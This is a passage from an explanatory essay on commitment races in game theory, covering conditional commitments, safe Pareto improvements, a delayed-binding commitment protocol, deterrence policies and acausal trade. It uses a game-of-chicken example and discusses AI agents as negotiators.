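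Updatelessness therefore moves the race to commit back to the agent's earliest beliefs. A policy can allow for learning more about the other side, but the agent must use those early beliefs to judge whether learning more is safe. If it expects knowledge to weaken its position, it will choose not to learn. Optimists reply that any system clever enough to matter would start with better beliefs and foresee the crash. That may be true of many systems, but every system starts with beliefs that leave something out, and other agents are among the hardest things to predict. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution had not been binding.

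### Commitments with conditions

Mira could commit to going straight unless Jonas has already committed to doing so. If he makes the same conditional commitment, they will not crash as long as they can agree who committed first. Conditional commitments also help with problems of trust. In Oechssler (2026), *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, players bind themselves to contribute to a common good in amounts that depend on what others contribute. When they play repeatedly and keep moving to better commitments, they reach contributions that cannot be changed to make one player better off without making another worse off.

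Players in such a dilemma all gain from an agreement, but conditional commitments help less when the players disagree about how to share the gains. "I will take half if you take half" conflicts with "I will take 60 per cent if you take 40". An agent also has to know what others might commit to before it can write sensible conditions. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes conditional commitments as a new opportunity for AI systems to cooperate, but warns that the ability to commit could also let them lock in incompatible demands. Two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either could verify that the other had done the same.

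The agenda proposes making a clash less harmful, without deciding who should win, through safe Pareto improvements. These are changes that leave every side at least as well off however they would have played the original game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explains that they are appealing because nobody can safely assume which equilibrium the players will choose, or that they will choose one at all. For example, Mira and Jonas might agree that if both commit to going straight, they will stop and each pay a fine worth −50 instead of crashing.

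But the fine could make them bolder. Going straight would now be worth the risk if the other driver was less than 50 per cent likely to do the same, up from 27 per cent. To be sure of gaining, they must also bind themselves to drive as if a clash still cost 100.

### A delay before commitments bind

*Boomerang* deals with commitments that clash because news of the first one arrived too late. All commitments go through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each agent published its commitment. The rules are:

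- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent can withdraw it until then.
- Before the delay ends, the agent submits its final decision as a hash, which keeps the decision secret until the agent reveals it. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
- A later commitment may depend on what happens to an earlier one, but normally not the other way round.

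With a delay of one minute, Mira and Jonas's race might run like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Mira publishes a commitment to go straight. |
| 0:02 | Jonas has not seen it yet, and publishes the same commitment. |
| 0:53 | Jonas submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Mira does not. |
| 0:55 | Mira submits a sealed decision to keep her commitment. |
| 1:07 | Both decisions are now open. Mira's commitment binds her, Jonas's lapses, and he swerves. |

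A fourth rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if both sides allow it. Jonas could then offer to stop his car, declare Mira the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

One commenter objected that a commitment Mira can withdraw is only a statement of intent, and that she would prefer to make a binding one elsewhere. Another replied that Mira loses nothing by using the protocol, because her commitment becomes final before Jonas has to decide. That is a good answer if she is sure of being first, but if she expects to be second, she has good reason to commit outside the system. *Boomerang* treats this as the hardest problem. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and hire a trusted agent to submit it in secret, or ignore other people's earlier commitments to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

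The protocol prevents the crash, but agents still have a reason to race because it rewards whoever commits first. Economic theory offers some support for letting agents withdraw. Chlass and Miettinen, who study bargaining experimentally, report earlier results in which players reach efficient deals when they can revoke their commitments at costs that everyone knows. Commitments then mainly affect how the players divide the gains.

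### Making aggression unprofitable

Jonas can also discourage racing by sometimes refusing to give way. Suppose he thinks it fair to toss a coin for who goes straight, which is worth −5 on average to each driver. If Mira throws away her wheel instead, he goes straight with probability x, so she expects 10 − 110x, which is less than −5 if x is above about 14 per cent. If Mira can read this policy before she acts, she does better by accepting the coin toss, and she has a reason to make her acceptance easy for him to verify.

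The policy leaves Jonas worse off when it fails to deter Mira. Going straight 14 per cent of the time against a driver who has already thrown away the wheel lowers his payoff from −20 to about −31. If Mira committed without considering how he would respond, he takes this loss for no benefit. She may also have her own idea of what is fair and punish him for departing from it, as the two AI systems did over their energy. Penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement would limit the damage, but they do not settle whose idea of fairness the drivers should use.

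### Committing before looking

In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI need not hurry to commit. On this view, an agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. If both agents delay simulating each other, they have plenty of time to think.

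The post applies this to a pie. Each side commits to a share without looking at what the other has chosen. If the demands overlap, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond what it was left, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. The result depends on the size of the overlap:

| Each side demands | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
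| 49% | 49%, with 2% left to share |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |

The second penalty is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30. If it met someone who asked for 51 instead, it would still get 49, so it would have lost nothing by demanding 70.

The author soon had doubts, and on 13 April gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to. A more serious problem emerged three days later. Suppose the other side has turned itself into a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent too simple to negotiate with, before considering how anyone would respond. The prospect of refusal cannot have deterred it, so it seems better to make an exception and give in. But if agents make that exception, those that turned themselves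 into rocks without knowing about the exception do best, and the race may start again.

A commenter answered that a refusal is aimed at whoever decided to become a rock. The commenter argued that if rocks profit, more agents will become rocks, and others will learn to suspect every rock they meet. The author thought this might be right, since even a simple agent might be able to imagine some of the simpler rules inside a complex agent and so foresee a refusal. By then the author had narrowed the claim for the original scheme to saying that it could stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

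### Agents that never meet

Kokotajlo worries most about races to commit first in acausal trade, where agents cannot communicate with or affect each other and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. A threat in that setting can reach its target only if the target thinks about the agent making it. The target can easily refuse to think about that agent, because refusing requires no action.

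Critics of the whole idea argue that such an agent would have no reason to look. It could only infer things about its supposed partner from a general picture of the universe. For every distant agent that might reward or punish some action, others could want the opposite, and no computer could model them all. Supporters answer that ordinary trades are uncertain too, and that a weak signal may be enough if the stakes are high.

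The objection is much weaker for copies of the same AI system, since each already contains an accurate model of the others. Copies also have less to gain by racing to move first. If one decides to demand 60 per cent, it should expect a copy in the same position to demand 60 per cent too.
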